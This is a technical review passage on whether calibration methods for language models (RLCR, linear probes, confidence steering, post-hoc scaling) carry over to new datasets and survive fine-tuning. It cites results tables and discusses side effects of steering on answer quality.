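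In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues gave an early demonstration, mainly with image classifiers, that a calibration fix can fail to carry over to different data. A temperature fitted on ordinary images worked well on similar images, but calibration worsened as the test images became more distorted. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks held up better.

Language models have the same problem. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a Llama model needed opposite corrections for exam questions and general instructions. Fine-tuning is affected too. After ADVICE training, Llama 3.1 8B's ECE was more than twice as high on logic problems as on trivia similar to its training questions.

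### RLCR outside its training questions

RLCR, which rewards right answers and penalises the squared error of the stated confidence, has had one of the broader tests. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, where each question comes with paragraphs to read, and tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, maths, common sense and graduate-level science. The second model in the table is a separate one trained to judge the RLVR model's answers.

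| Source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | Brier, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| RLVR, stated | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, token probability | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLVR, linear probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| RLVR, second model | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
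| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The base model's ECE is lower on the other sets mainly because it gets more of those questions right (53.3% against 39.7%). Its accuracy and ECE add up to about 93% in both cases, so its average confidence probably hardly changed. The RLVR model's stated confidence is close to 100% on every set. This makes it look well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where every method is right about 90% of the time. Across all six sets, its answers with a stated confidence of 80 to 90% were right only about 30% of the time.

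RLCR's AUROC hardly fell outside HotpotQA, while its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. On average, it still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well, but its level of confidence matched its accuracy less closely. Recalibrating on a small set of graded answers from the new subject could correct much of that. The RLVR model's token probabilities are a less attractive alternative here than on HotpotQA, because their AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.60, which Platt scaling can't reverse.

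Stating the average accuracy over the six sets as the confidence for every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.25. RLCR is the only method in the table with a better score.

Training on maths gave weaker results. On five datasets outside maths, RLCR had an ECE of 0.25, compared with 0.27 for the better of two second models. Both had a Brier score of 0.28, worse than the constant forecaster's 0.25. RLCR's clear lead therefore depends on what it was trained on. The lead held for two other models trained on HotpotQA. On the six other datasets, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.48 with RLVR and 0.20 with RLCR, and Qwen3-8B had 0.29 with RLVR and 0.17 with RLCR.

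Damani and colleagues offer three possible reasons why RLCR carries over better than a separate judge: the model writes out its doubts, its confidence has to keep up as its answers improve during training, and answering and judging use the same internal representations. Written doubts explain only a small part of the difference from RLVR, since leaving them out raised ECE on the other sets from 0.21 to 0.26. When they trained only the doubts and confidence of a finished RLVR model, ECE was 0.25 but AUROC was just 0.57. That fits the idea that learning both tasks together helps, although this run also started from a different model.

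"Beyond Binary Rewards" also describes a way to detect some overconfidence without marked answers, by adding up a model's confidence in different answers to the same question. If a model asked for Australia's capital gives Canberra 70% confidence in one reply and Sydney 60% in another, the total is 130%, which is too high because at most one of them can be right. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but higher on unfamiliar questions.

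### What a failing probe means for steering

The linear probe's ECE rose from 0.10 on HotpotQA to 0.38 elsewhere. Even on HotpotQA, it had learned little more than the average accuracy. Its Brier score there was 0.24, compared with 0.23 for stating 63% every time.

If the probe had kept giving about 63% on the other sets, its Brier score would have been around 0.26. Its actual score was 0.38, which a constant estimate of about 90% or about 18% would produce, so the probe's estimates must have drifted a long way. A likely cause is that a linear probe sums activations using fixed weights. Questions without paragraphs may produce activations unlike any in its training data, which can make the sum far too high or too low. The probe trained on maths also got worse, with ECE rising from 0.13 to 0.30.

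The two-stage method of Miao and Ungar steers a model's stated confidence towards a probe's estimate. If that estimate were wrong on new questions, steering would pass the error on to the stated confidence, and isotonic regression fitted on the old questions wouldn't correct it.

However, the probe that failed read only the final layer, which mostly serves to choose the next token, and it learned from single right or wrong answers. Miao and Ungar's probe learned from the success rate over many attempts, and for Qwen2.5 7B they report it at layer 21 of 28. An earlier layer may hold a signal that carries over better. But the second model in the table could use all its layers, and its ECE still rose from 0.07 to 0.24. Miao and Ungar measured the calibration of their full method only on MATH, so its ECE on other subjects is unknown.

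### Steering vectors on new questions and models

Miao and Ungar tested whether the steering vectors themselves carry over. They used vectors built from MATH questions on three other question sets, and applied vectors from base models to the instruction-tuned versions. The table shows average stated confidence, in per cent, at steering strengths of −0.75, 0 and 0.75.

| Model | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Instruction-tuned version |
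|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6, 18.7, 76.2 | 6.0, 24.2, 76.5 | 5.6, 21.9, 75.7 | 11.4, 87.8, 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.1, 33.8, 86.4 | 10.8, 41.0, 85.0 | 12.9, 43.2, 85.4 | 37.6, 63.2, 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.3, 64.0, 68.8 | 52.7, 59.2, 64.3 | 52.2, 59.6, 62.9 | 38.6, 88.4, 98.6 |

The vectors shift stated confidence as intended in every test, although Qwen's base model responds only weakly. Miao and Ungar conclude that the direction for stated confidence is general and partly survives post-training. They show that the vectors can control stated confidence, but not that it is calibrated on the new questions, and they report no ECE for any of these tests.

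To steer a model to the right stated confidence, a developer needs a good target and needs to know how stated confidence changes with steering strength, which differed between question sets. At a strength of 0.25, Llama stated an average confidence of 55.1% on MATH but 34.3% on MMLU with the MATH vector. A developer who used the MATH response curve to aim for 55% on MMLU would get a number about 21 points too low, even if 55% was the right target. Some of this gap may come from different prompts, since Llama's unsteered confidence on MMLU also differs between the two experiments.

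On a new subject, a developer can remeasure how stated confidence responds to steering using only new questions, because the measurement doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are right. Checking the probe requires answers marked right or wrong. A developer who has those can also fit Platt scaling directly to the stated confidence, which is simpler, so steering is worth using only if it outperforms Platt scaling on the new subject too.

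Instruction-tuned models usually need lower confidence, but steering had an uneven effect on Qwen's instruction-tuned version. Its average confidence fell from 88.4% to 86.5% at a steering strength of −0.25, to 75.5% at −0.50, and to 38.6% at −0.75. Miao and Ungar also suggest that these models are overconfident because their stated confidence doesn't reflect a signal of accuracy that they still have. The transfer test can't confirm this, because it concerns the direction for stated confidence. Checking it would require a probe for accuracy in the instruction-tuned models.

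### Side effects on the answers

Correcting a confidence score after the model has answered can't damage the answer, but training and steering can. For example, Damani and colleagues gave one model a short warm-up before RLCR training on maths. Outside maths, that model had the lowest ECE, 0.18, but only 43.8% of its answers were right, compared with 47.8% for the base model and 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up.

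When they read the model's replies, they found that it often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. They had first suspected that it had forgotten things. Adding a line to the prompt that told the model not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%, but ECE rose to 0.21 and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Some of the earlier calibration may therefore have come from low confidence in misplaced answers.

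Steering can also make a model's answers less accurate. When Miao and Ungar steered confidence during problem-solving, accuracy fell, and the loss grew as they moved the model's stated confidence further. They don't report how much it grew.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests for such side effects more broadly. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, compares 23 methods on two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method is meant to make the model write about a given concept, whatever the user asked. A judge model scores how clearly the concept appears, from 0 to 2. Eleven other measures track unwanted changes in fluency, relevance, knowledge, maths, social bias, refusals and other behaviour.

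Any activation steering method that produced more of the concept than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects on average. In over 99% of a million uniformly random weightings of the eleven measures, no other method beat the prompt on both counts, so the conclusion hardly depended on the weighting.

The next table shows results for the smaller model. DiffMean adds the difference between two average activations, much as Miao and Ungar do. A-PSR trains its interventions and applies them at every layer. Each pair of numbers gives the change for English prompts, then the average change for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. All three scores run from 0 to 2.

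| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 |
| DiffMean | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |

DiffMean produced the concept equally well in the other languages, but it damaged relevance and fluency more than twice as much. A developer who checked only for the concept would have missed the added damage.

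These results don't measure the side effects of steering confidence. Forcing an unrelated topic into a reply makes the reply less relevant, but changing a confidence number needn't affect the answer, especially if the model gives the number in a separate run. SteerScope also doesn't measure calibration, but it does give a reason to compare confidence steering with prompts on instruction-tuned models, since Miao and Ungar compared the two only on base models.

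### What ordinary fine-tuning does to confidence

A calibrated model can also lose its calibration when a developer later fine-tunes it for another purpose. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and Cheung (2026) fine-tuned six models of up to 14 billion parameters on translation, reading comprehension or school maths. They computed twelve confidence scores from token probabilities and repeated outputs before and after fine-tuning, but didn't test stated confidence.

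Their main measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, is computed by rejecting the least confident outputs first and tracking the average quality of the rest. It is 1 if the order is as good as sorting by true quality and 0 if it is no better than random. The ratio depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it measures discrimination, although they call it calibration.

After fine-tuning, 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and score got worse (43 significantly) and 104 got better (47 significantly). Flores and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict from the original model whether a score will get better or worse. But the even split may be partly an artefact. Average token probability rises with a model's confidence, while average token entropy falls. In all 18 pairings of model and task, when one of these two scores got better, the other got worse by almost exactly the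 same amount. This would happen if the analysis treated high entropy as high confidence.

Token probability alone improved in 13 of the 18 pairings, and four of the five declines were in maths. The starting point is also questionable, because some of the models couldn't really do the tasks before fine-tuning. When Flores and colleagues instead compared the models after their first pass through the training data with the final models, only two of the declines were significant.

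There is better evidence that fine-tuning raises token probabilities regardless of answer quality. In reading comprehension, 51% of Llama 3.1 8B's test answers gained confidence but lost quality between the first pass and the end of training. For the other five models, the share was 2% to 27%. One cause may be that fine-tuning raises the probability of any text resembling the training examples, right or wrong. One model first said correctly that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it said that lightning never does, with a score of 0.70. A temperature fitted before such training is likely to be too low afterwards.

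### Small models and short answers

Every test of whether RLCR and confidence steering carry over used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues used models with 3 billion parameters in their experiments on steering selected components. Miao and Ungar's method depends on finding usable directions for both accuracy and stated confidence, and they leave open whether larger models also represent the two along separate directions.

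The questions were also limited, because even those on new subjects had a single short correct answer. A legal memo may reach the right conclusion for two good reasons and one bad one, so there is no single outcome to compare with a stated confidence of 80%. Miao and Ungar acknowledge that they would have to rethink what the probe should predict for open-ended writing.
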